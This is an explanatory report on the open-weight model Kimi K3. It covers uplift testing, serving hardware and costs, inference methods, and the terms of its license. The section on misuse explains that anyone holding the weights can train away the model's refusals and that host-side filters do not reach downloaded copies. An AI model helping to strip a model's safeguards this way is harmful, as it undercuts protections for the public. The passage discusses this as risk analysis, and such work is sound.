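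Researchers test whether a model helps by running uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with people who don't. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes these trials alongside automated tests and attempts by experts to misuse a model, and calls the whole field methodologically immature. Public evidence on K3's potential for biological and chemical misuse is thin, because the government assessment covered only cybersecurity and AISI's list of publications to late October 2026 has no later test of K3.

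### Why a release cannot be undone

A company that offers a model as a service can limit misuse by checking who its customers are, watching for suspicious patterns, closing accounts, and running separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. All of these measures run on the company's servers, so they don't apply to someone who downloads the weights and runs the model independently.

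The weights do include the model's own tendency to refuse, but anyone running a copy can train it further, which can weaken refusals as well as add skills. If researchers discover a way around a hosted model's safeguards, the company can fix it for everyone the same day, whereas a fix to open weights reaches only the people who choose to install it. Even if Moonshot deleted K3's page, every copy on other servers would still work.

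Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested K3 on Moonshot's hosted service with its filter active, and on another host that ran the official weights without a filter. The second setup also had reasoning turned off, so any difference in behavior could have more than one cause.

K3's size gives some protection against misuse. An attacker needs either expensive hardware to run it privately or a commercial host, which may filter requests and keep records. Compressed versions and cheaper hardware will weaken this protection over time.

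Developers can also try to limit what a model learns. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models by leaving dangerous material out of their training data. The method worked with little harm to the models' other abilities, but further training could sometimes restore the dangerous ones. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If the limit lies in the weights, every copy will have it, though perhaps not permanently. The limit does not affect K3, which remains available.

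### The case for openness

Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions practical advantages of open weights alongside the risk of removable guardrails. Users can adapt the model to their needs, and researchers can collaborate on it more easily. Outsiders can also test it without asking its maker. Irregular could run K3 on its own machines. Anyone who doubts the results can repeat the tests on the same version years from now, which isn't possible with a hosted model once its maker has replaced it.

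Security work provides a stronger argument, because filters on closed models can't easily distinguish defenders from attackers. A defender may need to write an exploit to check whether a flaw is dangerous, and GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block that sort of request. A defender may also be unwilling to send details of an ongoing break-in to another company. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off an attack.

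K3 seems useful for defensive security work. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (October 2026) tested how well agents could use reports about attackers to build ways of detecting them. K3 scored 0.72 out of 1 overall. On the research part alone it scored 0.86, behind Claude Opus 5 (0.96) and GLM-5.3 (0.90). Defenders who needed an open model in October therefore had at least one good alternative to K3, GLM-5.3.

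The main objection is about timing, because an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, while a defender has to find it, write a fix and get it installed everywhere. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, argues that the gap is shrinking between the controllable frontier and what he calls the "lawless openly diffused frontier". He quotes AISI's warning that defenders have only a short window to prepare before today's best cyber capabilities may become available without safeguards. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot and doesn't release its models' weights, but AISI has no such commercial interest.

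Much of the disagreement is about which models to compare K3 with. K3 is weak at cyberattacks compared with the best closed models, but those have safeguards, so the better comparison is with models anyone could already download. Compared with those, K3 raised the ExploitBench score from 24% to 32% and the average progress through the simulated network from 11 steps to 17. K3 produced no full exploit in 41 tries on ExploitBench, and the increase, though real, seems tolerable given the benefits.

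The same reasoning becomes less reassuring when developers apply it repeatedly. *Beam Model Technical Report* defends the release of its model partly by arguing that the model adds almost nothing to the biological risk from existing open-weight models. Each release can pass such a test while the baseline risk keeps rising, and no one can lower it again.

Tests at the time of release also don't show how capable a model can become with more training. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further post-training. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists software security among the things it does very well. Moonshot made that improvement in about three months. Anyone with K3's weights, enough computing power and suitable practice tasks could attempt the same, with or without Moonshot's limits on cyberattacks.

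## The hardware needed to run the model

Weights that anyone can download are only useful to someone with a computer that can hold them. GPUs calculate fast because their own memory is fast, so in normal use everything the model needs has to be there:

- The weights take up 1,561 GB.
- Each request needs a cache, which takes up about 29 GB for a full context window and much less for a short chat.
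- The software needs working space for intermediate results and for data in transit between GPUs. According to a deployment report on K3's Hugging Face page, SGLang's recommended settings for Nvidia's H200 keep 15% of the memory free for this.

### Which machines can hold K3

Most AI servers have eight GPUs. Nvidia specifies 141 GB of memory for the H200, a Hopper chip, and 180 GB for the B200 and 288 GB for the B300, which belong to the newer Blackwell generation. The GB300 NVL72 is a rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs of the B300 class on a single NVLink network. This table shows how many full-length requests would fit beside one copy of the weights if the software could divide everything evenly:

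| Machine | Total memory | Left after the weights | Left after working space | Full-length requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H200s | 1,128 GB | 433 GB short | – | – |
| 8 B200s | 1,440 GB | 121 GB short | – | – |
| 8 B300s | 2,304 GB | 743 GB | 397 GB | 13 |
| 16 H200s | 2,256 GB | 695 GB | 357 GB | 12 |
| 16 B200s | 2,880 GB | 1,319 GB | 887 GB | 30 |
| 72-GPU rack | 20,736 GB | 19,175 GB | 16,065 GB | about 550 |

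LMCache, a project that makes caching software, has verified K3 on eight B300 GPUs, and Dell's model catalog lists its XE9780, a server with eight B300s, as compatible. The vLLM project says K3 "can barely fit" on eight B300s and gives 16 as the minimum for B200s. Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud company, wrote that K3 can't realistically run on one 8-GPU machine, but it assumed 192 GB per GPU, the B200's nominal size. Eight B200s have 1,536 GB, which is 25 GB too little for the weights alone. Eight B300s have 50% more memory.

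DigitalOcean puts the minimum at 11 H200s, but the model needs at least 12, because 11 have only 1,551 GB of memory (11 × 141 GB). In practice that means 16, because the GPUs come in groups of eight.

### Why the real capacity is lower

The 16-H200 system in the deployment report could cache only 308,608 tokens, less than a third of one full-length request. Going by the table, it would have room for 12 such requests.

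The main reason is how the software divides the work. With tensor parallelism, the usual method, each GPU handles some of the attention heads. In K3's MLA layers, all 96 heads read the same compressed entry for each token, so each GPU in a group of sixteen must store a complete copy of that cache. The weights also took up 102.75 GB per GPU, compared with 98 GB for an even split.

LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes a way around this called decode context parallelism, which divides the cache by token position. With eight GPUs, the first stores tokens 0, 8, 16 and so on, the second stores tokens 1, 9, 17 and so on. Each GPU computes attention over its own tokens, then passes on its result and the sum of its softmax exponentials, which is used to weight that result. If one GPU gets 10 with a sum of 3 and another gets 2 with a sum of 1, the combined answer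 is (3 × 10 + 1 × 2) / 4 = 8, the same as if one GPU had processed all the tokens.

On eight GB300s, this raised the capacity from 1.5 million cached tokens to 12.2 million, or from one full-length request to eleven, close to the 13 in the table. Storing the cache at 8 bits instead of 16, as many of vLLM's recipes do, roughly doubles this capacity.

The KDA layers don't have this problem. Each head has its own state, so the GPUs can split the states by head without copying anything.

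### How fast one user can get an answer

To generate a token, the GPUs have to read every weight that takes part in the calculation. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, and at half a byte each that would be 52 GB. The real figure is much higher, because only the routed experts are in 4 bits:

| Read for each token | Weights | Bits per weight | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 routed experts in each of 92 layers | 48.6 billion | 4.25 | 26 GB |
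| Attention | 36 billion | 16 | 72 GB |
| Shared experts and the rest | about 20 billion | 16 | 39 GB |
| Total | 104 billion | | 137 GB |

LMSYS puts the attention weights at 61 GB for the KDA layers and 11 GB for the MLA layers. The routed experts make up 98% of K3's weights but less than a fifth of the data the GPUs read when serving a single user. Nvidia's version of K3, which stores most attention weights in 8 bits, is therefore only slightly smaller overall but reduces the data read for a single user by a larger proportion.

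A B300 can read about 8 TB per second from its memory, so eight of them can read the 137 GB needed for each token in 2.1 milliseconds. That limits one user to about 470 tokens per second on a short text. For sixteen H200s, at 4.8 TB per second each, the limit is about 560.

| One user, no drafting | Ceiling from memory speed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GB300s, vLLM | 470 tokens/s | 111 tokens/s |
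| 16 GB300s, vLLM | 930 tokens/s | 118 tokens/s |
| 16 H200s, SGLang | 560 tokens/s | 16.8 tokens/s |

Doubling the number of GB300s made vLLM only 6% faster, so memory speed isn't what limits it. Each token must pass through 93 attention layers and 92 expert layers in order, and each layer requires starting several small GPU programs and exchanging results between GPUs. LMSYS began at 44 tokens per second with SGLang and reached about 113, mostly by merging these small steps. The largest single gain came from faster communication.

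The H200 system was far slower. Hopper chips have no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so they must convert the weights to a larger format during computation, and the deployment report attributes the low speed to this. The slower network between the system's two servers probably contributed. K3 always reasons before it answers. Generating 20,000 tokens, including the reasoning, takes about three minutes at 113 tokens per second and twenty minutes at 16.8.

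The maximum generation speed falls as the text gets longer. At a million tokens, a GPU that holds a full copy of the cache must read 29 GB of cache for every new token, in addition to its 17 GB share of the weights. This limits eight B300s to about 170 tokens per second. If the GPUs split the cache by position, the limit is about 390 tokens per second.

### Why serving needs many users and many GPUs

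A server normally generates tokens for many requests at once, one token per request per step. Every request uses the same attention weights and shared experts, so the GPUs read them once per step regardless of the number of requests. The routed experts differ between requests, but they overlap more as the number of requests grows. If the router chose experts evenly at random, n requests would need on average 896 × (1 − (55/56)ⁿ) different experts per layer.

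| Requests at once | Experts needed per layer | Weights read per step | Weights read per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 137 GB | 137 GB |
| 8 | 120 | 305 GB | 38 GB |
| 64 | 613 | 1,101 GB | 17 GB |
| 256 | 887 | 1,543 GB | 6 GB |

When the GPUs serve 256 requests at once, they read nearly the whole model in every step, but they read only 1/23 as much per token as they do for a single user. Someone who runs K3 alone on eight B300s pays for the whole machine but uses very little of its capacity.

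More requests also make each user wait longer. Reading 1,543 GB takes eight B300s at least 24 milliseconds, which limits each user to about 40 tokens per second. Sixty-four GPUs working as one group could read the same amount in 3 milliseconds. Each GPU would hold 24 GB of weights instead of 195 GB, leaving 220 GB for caches after working space, compared with 50 GB on an 8-GPU machine. Large groups often keep a full copy of the attention weights on every GPU, which reduces the cache space by about 70 GB, to about 150 GB per GPU, still three times as much as on an 8-GPU machine.

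Moonshot's launch post therefore recommends "supernodes", groups of 64 or more accelerator chips on one fast network, for efficiency. K3 can run on fewer chips, and Lambda, a cloud company, runs one copy on 16 GPUs. The vLLM project warns that when the experts are spread over many GPUs, the network can limit the speed for each user.

Many operators also use separate servers for reading prompts and generating answers. Reading a prompt involves a lot of arithmetic on many tokens at once, while generating an answer mostly involves reading weights and caches. A server that does both has to interrupt people's answers whenever a long prompt arrives. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes a small provider using one machine with eight B300s to read prompts and another to generate answers. The first machine keeps about 3 TB of caches in ordinary memory, so a programming session can resume after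 a pause without K3 rereading everything.

LMSYS also changed how the prompt machine divides the model. Each of its eight GPUs holds about 12 complete layers, and pieces of the prompt pass through the GPUs in sequence. Each GPU only has to send its results to the next GPU, mostly while it processes another piece. This machine could read 1.45 to 1.72 times as many tokens per second as one with a more conventional division. LMSYS measured 2,633 tokens per second per GPU, counting both input and output, with two such machines supplying two that generated answers.

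### Reusing text that K3 has already read

Each request from an agent repeats the instructions, the files and all the previous steps, and adds a little new text. With prefix caching, the server processes only the new text.

KDA overwrites its state at every token, so the server can resume only from points where it saved a copy. *A Preview of Production-Scale Kimi K3 Support on vLLM* (vLLM, 2026) calls this the hardest part of supporting K3.

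A saved set of KDA states for all 69 layers takes 232 MB at 16 bits, as much as the MLA cache for about 8,400 tokens. The MLA cache for a 320,000-token conversation is 8.8 GB. Saving the KDA states every 32,000 tokens adds 2.3 GB, while saving them every 128 tokens would add 580 GB.

A second difficulty was that vLLM could reuse text only up to the end of a complete memory block. Because the states are so large, vLLM allocates memory for them in blocks that correspond to thousands of tokens. With blocks of 8,192 tokens, for example, if two requests shared their first 8,000 tokens, the second could reuse none of them. Moonshot and the vLLM developers changed vLLM so that a match can end partway through a block. If matches can end every 128 tokens, the second request can skip 7,936 tokens, provided the server saved a state at that point. The server copies the saved state before continuing,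 so the original stays intact for other requests.

The server still has to predict which points are worth saving. vLLM always saves the state at the end of a prompt, because an agent's next request usually begins with the entire previous one. It can also save states at fixed intervals, or when the same beginning appears a second time. SGLang saves a state where a new request diverges from an earlier one, since other requests may well diverge at the same point.

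Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens for new input and $0.30 for input it can reuse. It reports that it can reuse more than 90% of the input in programming work. At 90%, the average price of input is $0.57 per million tokens.

### Letting a small model guess ahead

Speculative decoding speeds up generation with a small, fast draft model:

1. The draft model proposes the next few tokens, often seven.
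2. K3 processes all of them in one pass, which gives its own probabilities at every position.
3. The software accepts the proposed tokens in order until the first one it rejects, and replaces that one with a token based on K3's probabilities.

In the standard method, if the draft model gave a token a probability of 0.6 and K3 gives it 0.3, the software accepts the token half the time. If K3's probability is higher, the software always accepts the token. The step that replaces rejected tokens corrects for the difference, so the output has the same distribution as K3's own and the draft model affects only speed.

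vLLM used a draft model called DSpark from the company Inferact. It averaged 4.73 tokens per pass for programming and similarly predictable tasks, but only 2.61 for creative writing. For a single user, the speed rose from 111 to 331 tokens per second on eight GB300s and from 118 to 370 on sixteen. LMSYS reached about 423 with a draft model it had trained for the same purpose.

KDA also makes this harder. When K3 checks eight positions, its KDA states change at each one, and if the software rejects the fourth token, it has to go back to the state after the third. The simple solution is to save the states at every position, which takes about 3.5 GB per request. ReplaySSM saves only the inputs to each update, about 0.11 GB, and repeats the updates for the accepted tokens. Rots lists ReplaySSM among the serving methods in the K3 report. Moonshot's own draft model uses EAGLE-3, an existing design,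 according to Rots and Diogenes.

The gain shrinks on a busy server. When there are few requests, checking extra tokens adds almost no time because the GPUs are mostly waiting. When there are many, the extra tokens take up GPU time that other requests need, and in ordinary chat about five of every eight positions are wasted. LMSYS therefore estimates how likely each proposed token is to be accepted and drops the unlikely ones before K3 checks them. With 256 simultaneous chat requests, this gave 68% more output than checking every proposed token.

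A draft model can also become much less effective on very long texts. In *Kimi-K3-DSpark acceptance collapses beyond approximately 128K context on H200*, users with 16 H200s report a sharp drop in accepted tokens somewhere above 107,000 tokens of context. K3 then answers more slowly, but its answers stay correct.

### Software and supported chips

vLLM and SGLang have both supported K3 since the day of the release. This was possible because their developers had the design in advance. The eleven days between K3's launch and the download were the vLLM team's idea, to give open-source programmers a finished model to work with and a fixed date.

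vLLM's recipe asks for at least eight GB300s or eight of AMD's MI355X or MI350X, which have as much memory as the B300, and recommends several machines for real traffic. It also links to a version of K3 for Huawei's Ascend chips. Nvidia's Dynamo, which coordinates vLLM or SGLang across many machines, has a configuration with 32 H200s, twice the number that the weights require. vLLM also supported K3.1 Pro from its first day.

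Early users ran into problems outside these preferred configurations. The H200 deployment report describes switching from vLLM to SGLang because vLLM put about 130 GB of weights on each GPU, whether there were 16 or 32 GPUs, which left almost no room for caches. However, vLLM's hardware list marks a system of two H200 servers as verified, and the users who reported the drop in accepted draft tokens evidently got such a system to work.

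When K3 was released, vLLM had prefix caching off by default, so operators had to turn it on to avoid reprocessing each agent's history at every step. K3 also sometimes writes tool calls in a format that vLLM can't recognize. The vLLM project recommends checking tool calls and retrying when one comes back empty.

### Paying per token or running a machine

SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* estimates that a B300 costs a very large cloud company $2.26 per hour to own. Eight cost about $18 per hour, or about $13,000 per 30-day month. A smaller buyer would pay more. The calculation below uses an example rental price of $5 per GPU per hour, or $28,800 a month for eight, and its results change in proportion to that price.

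How much the same work costs through Moonshot's API depends on the mix of tokens. Suppose one step of a programming agent has 50,000 input tokens, 90% of them reusable, and 1,000 output tokens:

- 45,000 reused tokens at $0.30 per million cost $0.0135.
- 5,000 new input tokens at $3 per million cost $0.015.
- 1,000 output tokens at $15 per million cost $0.015.

The step costs $0.0435, or about $0.85 per million tokens of all kinds. Running a machine is cheaper above these volumes:

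| | Owned at $2.26 per GPU-hour | Rented at $5 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 8 B300s per month | $13,000 | $28,800 |
| Break-even number of agent steps | 299,000 | 662,000 |
| Break-even number of tokens | 15 billion | 34 billion |
| Output this requires, averaged over the month | 115 tokens/s | 255 tokens/s |

Eight such GPUs can handle these volumes. LMSYS replayed real programming sessions on eight GB300s and got 541 output tokens per second from 48 sessions at once. The owned machine would therefore break even at 21% of that output and the rented one at 47%.

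SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300*, with runs up to mid-August, suggests a higher capacity. It puts the cost at $0.10 per million tokens, including input, when each user gets 50 tokens per second. At $2.26 per GPU per hour, that is about 50,000 tokens per second for eight GPUs. With the mix above, nearly 1,000 of those tokens would be output, and the machines would break even at 12% and 26%. But SemiAnalysis used its own set of agent tasks. If those reuse more input than the example does, the real capacity for this mix is lower.

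These percentages are averages over every hour of the month, and eight hours a day on 22 working days is 24% of a month. By the LMSYS figure, a company that uses K3 only in office hours would have to keep an owned machine almost fully busy throughout those hours to break even, and a rented one could not break even at all if the company also had to pay for it at night. When a machine is that busy, each of the 48 sessions gets only about 11 tokens per second. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists an output speed of 32.9 for K3's API, presumably in tokens per second.

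The calculation leaves out staff and spare machines. Hiring an engineer for $15,000 a month would more than double the break-even volume for the owned machine, and buying a second server in case the first one fails would double the hardware cost. For most companies, the API, from Moonshot or another host, is cheaper. A private machine makes sense for a company that has steady work around the clock or can't send its data to anyone else.

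The choice of chip matters a great deal, especially for fast answers. These are SemiAnalysis' costs to an owner per million tokens:

| Speed for each user | B200 | B300 | GB300 rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 105 tokens/s | $0.21 | $0.16 | $0.13 |
| About 155 tokens/s | $0.44 | $0.30 | $0.19 |

The H200 is expensive to run this model on, despite its lower hourly cost of $1.22. SemiAnalysis' comparison with the GB300 puts it at $4.85 per million tokens, more than five times the API price in the example. That figure is the same at all three speeds compared and comes from serving about one request at a time, so a busier H200 system would cost less per token.

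Organizations that run K3 privately can also train it further. LMSYS did this with reinforcement learning on 64 GB300s for 12 hours, which would cost an owner of the hardware about $1,800 at SemiAnalysis' estimate of $2.31 per GPU-hour. LMSYS left the 4-bit weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional weights. K3's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 13 to 23 out of 30. Answers were limited to 4,096 tokens, which is very short for K3, so part of the improvement may come from learning to finish within that limit.

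### Small and consumer machines

K3 is too large for any single GPU or ordinary PC. The heavily compressed versions need 540 to 600 GB, which a server without a GPU can hold if it has enough ordinary memory. That memory is much slower than a GPU's. A current server processor with 12 memory channels can read about 0.6 TB per second, less than a tenth of what one B300 can.

The compressed versions require reading less data per token. In qtum's 580 GB version, which stores the experts at about 1.56 bits per weight, the 16 experts used in each layer total 9.5 GB per token. Judging by the file size, the rest of the model takes up about 49 GB, and nearly all of it must be read for every token. The total is about 57 GB per token, which limits speed to roughly 11 tokens per second. At that speed, a 20,000-token answer would take at least half an hour.

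A desktop PC with 64 GB of memory could hold the 49 GB and read the experts from its solid-state drive as needed. A very fast drive delivers about 14 GB per second, so reading 9.5 GB takes 0.7 seconds. At that rate, the same answer would take nearly four hours. That may be fast enough for a question left to run overnight, but an agent that needs hundreds of steps would take weeks.

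## What the Kimi K3 License allows and requires

The Kimi K3 License, which Moonshot AI published with the weights, is about one page long and consists of a grant of permission and five numbered sections. Most people and companies can use K3 for free, including for commercial work. The main exception is that companies selling access to language models first need a separate agreement with Moonshot if they belong to a group with more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months.

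A company of any size can use K3 without asking permission, as long as neither it nor an affiliate sells access to language models. ChinaTechNews' *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026) reported the day after the release that businesses and other large-scale users would need commercial licenses, which is wrong for most businesses.

### What anyone may do

The grant follows the MIT license, which also covers Moonshot's training tools. It gives anyone who obtains a copy of K3 free permission to use, change, distribute and sell it. Moonshot added wording for AI models, so the grant covers weights and configuration files as well as program code and expressly allows fine-tuning and derivative works.

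The companies and volunteers who published compressed or converted copies of K3 therefore didn't need Moonshot's permission, but Section 1 requires them to include the copyright notice and the license text with every copy. The conditions also apply to whoever receives the copy, so a large cloud company that downloads a compressed K3 from a volunteer still needs the separate agreement.

Section 1 also makes compliance with "applicable laws and regulations" a condition, without naming a country. Unlike some other model licenses, this one has no list of forbidden uses, such as weapons development. It also does not ban training other models on K3's output.

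### When a company needs a separate agreement

Section 2 applies if all of the following are true:

- The company or one of its affiliates runs a "Model as a Service" business.
- The company and its affiliates together have more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 consecutive months.
- The company wants to use K3, or something derived from it, for a commercial purpose.

Model as a Service means letting third parties run or fine-tune a language model, for example through an API, with "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". The definition excludes end-user products in which the model works only inside specific features or a harness. It also excludes services that only pass requests to a model hosted by someone else. OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, seems to fit that description, but the companies that run K3 on their own machines and offer it through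 OpenRouter don't.

The definition covers language models in general, so a company that sells access only to its own model and has never offered K3 still runs a Model as a Service business.

The revenue test counts the group's revenue from all sources. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* ("Open-source models don't want everyone to use them for free", 2026) compares a start-up that earns $19 million a year, all from selling model access, with a cloud company that has $10 billion in revenue. The start-up doesn't need an agreement, but the cloud company may need one as soon as it starts to offer K3, before it has earned anything from the model.

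The 12 months don't have to be a calendar year. Suppose a start-up has these revenues:

| | First half | Second half | Calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $4 million | $10 million | $14 million |
| 2027 | $11 million | $7 million | $18 million |

Neither year reaches $20 million, but the 12 months from July 2026 to June 2027 add up to $21 million. The license doesn't make clear whether the company would be free again if its revenue later fell. The word "any" suggests that a single such period is enough, however long ago it was.

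The license also has no grace period. A company has to sign the agreement before it uses K3 commercially, but a growing start-up may already have customers who depend on K3 by the time its revenue passes $20 million. It would do better to contact Moonshot earlier than to negotiate in that position.

Tencent Tech's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* ("Kimi wants a 30% share from Microsoft, Amazon and Google") points out that passing the threshold only obliges a company to negotiate. Moonshot is asking the largest cloud companies for up to 30% of their K3 revenue, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), but the license doesn't specify that figure or any other price. It also doesn't oblige Moonshot to offer reasonable terms, or any terms, so Moonshot can in effect decide which large hosts may sell K3.

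### When a product has to display "Kimi K3"

Section 3 requires commercial products and services that use K3 to "prominently" display the name "Kimi K3" in their user interface if they have more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

The $20 million figure in section 2 is for the whole group over 12 months, while the one in section 3 is for a single product in a single month, or $240 million a year. A programming tool that earns $5 million a month is far below the section 3 figure.

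The license refers to the product's users and revenue, not just those that come from K3. A shopping app with 120 million monthly users would therefore have to display the name even if it used K3 only to answer questions about returns.

Moonshot took this wording almost unchanged from the Kimi K2 license, and open-source specialists had already found it unclear. Maffulli (2025) raised the K2 clause in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, on a mailing list of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source. ("Badgeware" is software whose license requires users to display a name or logo.) Fontana (2025) replied that he couldn't tell what it means for a model to be "used for" a product. He also asked whether a note that the company used Kimi would be enough, or whether the product had to carry the name as if it were its own brand.

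Duan (2025) asked whether a company that uses Kimi only to clean a data set, and then trains its own model on that data, has used Kimi "for" the new model. Duan also asked how to count monthly users when the license allows sublicensing. For instance, if a firm supplies a K3-based assistant to 50 retailers with 3 million users each, no retailer comes near the threshold, but together they have 150 million users. Whether the name has to appear depends on whether the retailers' assistants count as one service or as 50 separate ones.

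### The two exemptions

Section 4 exempts internal use and use through Moonshot or its certified partners from both the separate agreement and the requirement to display the name.

Internal use means use that does not make K3, its outputs or its "underlying capabilities" available to third parties. Having K3 summarize a meeting for colleagues at a cloud company is clearly internal. But if K3 writes code that the company ships to customers, its output reaches third parties, and on a literal reading the exemption no longer applies.

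Moonshot may not intend to be that strict. In a release-day statement reported by Wallstreetcn, the company described K3 as free for internal research and development and for embedding in products for end users. Internal development is largely meant to produce things for customers. But the statement isn't part of the license, and a large company's lawyers may not want to rely on it.

The other exemption covers K3 "accessed through Moonshot AI's official products or certified inference partners". The license doesn't explain how a host becomes certified. Tencent Tech reports that Moonshot's developer site advertises access through "inference partners", but it isn't clear that every partner is certified under the license. A customer with a very large product should ask its host to confirm that it is certified.

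Customers of a hosted service also have to accept the host's terms, which can be stricter than the license. Databricks, which sells data and AI services, forbids its customers to use Kimi models or their output to build or train anything that competes with those models. It can also suspend a customer's access if it suspects a violation. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026) covers the company's own website and apps. A company that wants to train its own model on K3's output may have more freedom if it runs the weights itself.

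### Warranty and missing clauses

Under section 5, Moonshot provides the K3 software and its output "as is" and accepts no liability for damages. It gives no warranty of any kind, including on whether K3 infringes other people's rights. If K3 writes faulty code that causes a loss, or someone sues a user over copied text in an answer, the license gives the user no claim against Moonshot.

The license has no clause on termination, governing law or patents. The MIT license has none either, but it requires so little that disputes are rare. These omissions matter more in the K3 license because its conditions could involve a lot of money.

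The license has no termination clause, so Moonshot has no stated right to withdraw permission from people who follow the conditions, or to change the terms for copies they already have. But permission depends on meeting the conditions, so Moonshot could argue that a company that breaks them has no right to use K3 at all. The license includes no grace period for correcting a mistake.

The license also doesn't specify which country's law applies or which court would hear a dispute. If Moonshot accused a host in Texas of selling access without an agreement, the two sides might first have to argue about where to hold the case. The location could affect the result, because the license doesn't define important words such as "affiliate", and courts in different countries may interpret them differently.

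Unlike Apache-2.0 and some other licenses, the Kimi K3 License does not include an explicit patent license. A K3 user would have to argue that permission to use the software implies permission to use any Moonshot patents on the software's methods.

### How it differs from the K2 license

Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which came with Kimi K2, adds one paragraph to the MIT license, a requirement to display "Kimi K2".

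| | Kimi K2 license | Kimi K3 license |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agreement | Never | For groups that sell model access and have over $20 million in revenue in 12 months |
| Display of the name | Over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | The same |
| Exemptions | None | Internal use; use through Moonshot or certified partners |
| Compliance with the law | Not mentioned | A condition of the license |
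| No warranty for | The software | The software and its output |

The K3 license is much stricter than K2's for companies that host the model. It is slightly more lenient about displaying the name, because it exempts customers of partners and K2's license did not.

A dispute over Cursor's programming tool shows how that exemption could matter. In March 2026 Cursor released a model called Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* describes how users found signs of Kimi in the model and Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5. Moonshot publicly supported Cursor, explaining in a statement reprinted by Willison (2026) that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI as part of an "authorized commercial partnership". If a product based on K3 used a certified partner in the same way, section 4 would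 exempt it from the display requirement without any special arrangement.

Many pages still wrongly describe K3's license as "modified MIT". Enterprise DNA's *Kimi K3 Weights Drop Today* (2026) made this mistake on the day of the release, and NVIDIA's page for a hosted trial of K3 (2026), dated August 20, also contained it. The newsletter Roo traces the mistake to Moonshot's earlier models, since K2, K2.6 and K2.7 Code all had a modified MIT license.

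ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of software licenses, classifies the K2 license as "Permissive" in its entry *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*. A large host that assumed K3 had the same license could make an expensive mistake by selling access without realizing it needed an agreement. Nvidia's page describes K3 as "ready for commercial or non-commercial use", which is true for most companies but not for a large host without an agreement.

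### Six companies that want to use K3

These are the likely results for six kinds of company that run the weights themselves:

| Company | Separate agreement | Display of "Kimi K3" |
|---|---|---|
| A bank that uses K3 internally | No | No |
| A software firm with K3 inside its product | No | Only above the section 3 thresholds |
| A start-up that sells API access and has $5 million in yearly revenue | No | No |
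| A large cloud company that sells API access | Yes | Only above the section 3 thresholds |
| A retailer whose sister company sells model access | Not for internal use, but for other commercial uses | Only above the section 3 thresholds |
| A firm that sells a fine-tuned K3 | Depends on how it sells it | Only above the section 3 thresholds |

The bank needs no agreement, even with billions in revenue, because it doesn't sell access to models. That remains true if it later lets K3 answer customers' questions in its app, because K3 works only inside one feature of the app. That use is no longer internal, though, so the bank would have to display the name if the app has more than 100 million monthly users. The bank could also need an agreement if another company in its group sells access to language models.

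Suppose the software firm earns $50 million a year from accounting software that uses K3 to explain entries. If it then offers an API that lets customers send K3 any prompt, it is running a Model as a Service business. Its accounting revenue counts toward the $20 million threshold, so it would need an agreement before selling any API access.

A general chatbot built on K3 is harder to classify. Its users can type whatever they want, which sounds like meaningful control over the inputs, but it is also an end-user product, and the software around the model could count as a harness. The exclusion was probably written for narrower products, since it requires the model to be "solely embedded within specific features or harnesses". A large company planning such a chatbot should ask Moonshot whether the exclusion applies.

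For the start-up, the main question is who its affiliates are. In business contracts, affiliates are usually companies that control each other or have the same owner. On that reading, a large investor with a small stake wouldn't count, but a parent company would. A start-up with $5 million in revenue that belongs to a telephone company would therefore need an agreement from the beginning.

The large cloud company clearly needs an agreement to sell K3 through an API. If it only rents out GPUs and a customer installs K3 on them, the customer is the one using K3. A service that installs K3 on a customer's rented machines with one click falls between these cases. Whether that counts as Model as a Service may be debatable, but the company already has a Model as a Service business for other models, so it needs an agreement for any commercial use of K3. The one-click service looks like a commercial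 use.

### How far "any commercial purpose" reaches

The retailer in the table wants to put a K3 shopping assistant on its website. Its sister company sells access to language models, and the group earns far more than $20 million. The retailer needs an agreement because the assistant serves a commercial purpose, even though it isn't Model as a Service. A rival of the same size without such a sister company could use K3 for the same assistant for free.

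Interconnected, a blog that examined the license on the day of the release, says it restricts reselling K3 as a cloud service. That is probably what Moonshot cares about most, but the license's wording is broader. Moonshot may have chosen the broader wording to stop large groups from moving their K3 business into a small subsidiary, but counting affiliates' revenue would already prevent that, and Moonshot could have limited the agreement to companies that sell access to K3 itself.

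The retailer can still use K3 internally, for example to analyze its own sales. But it isn't clear whether the other companies in the group are third parties. If they are, a cloud company that runs K3 for its sister companies' employees is not using it internally, even though nothing leaves the group. The license doesn't define "commercial purpose" either. If a cloud company's research lab published a study that included K3's answers, the answers would reach third parties. The internal-use exemption wouldn't apply, so the lab would have to argue that the study isn't commercial.

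### Selling a fine-tuned version

The license applies the same terms to derivative works as to K3 itself. A firm that sells API access to a fine-tuned version needs an agreement once its group passes $20 million. A firm that puts the fine-tuned version inside a product is in the same position as the software firm above.

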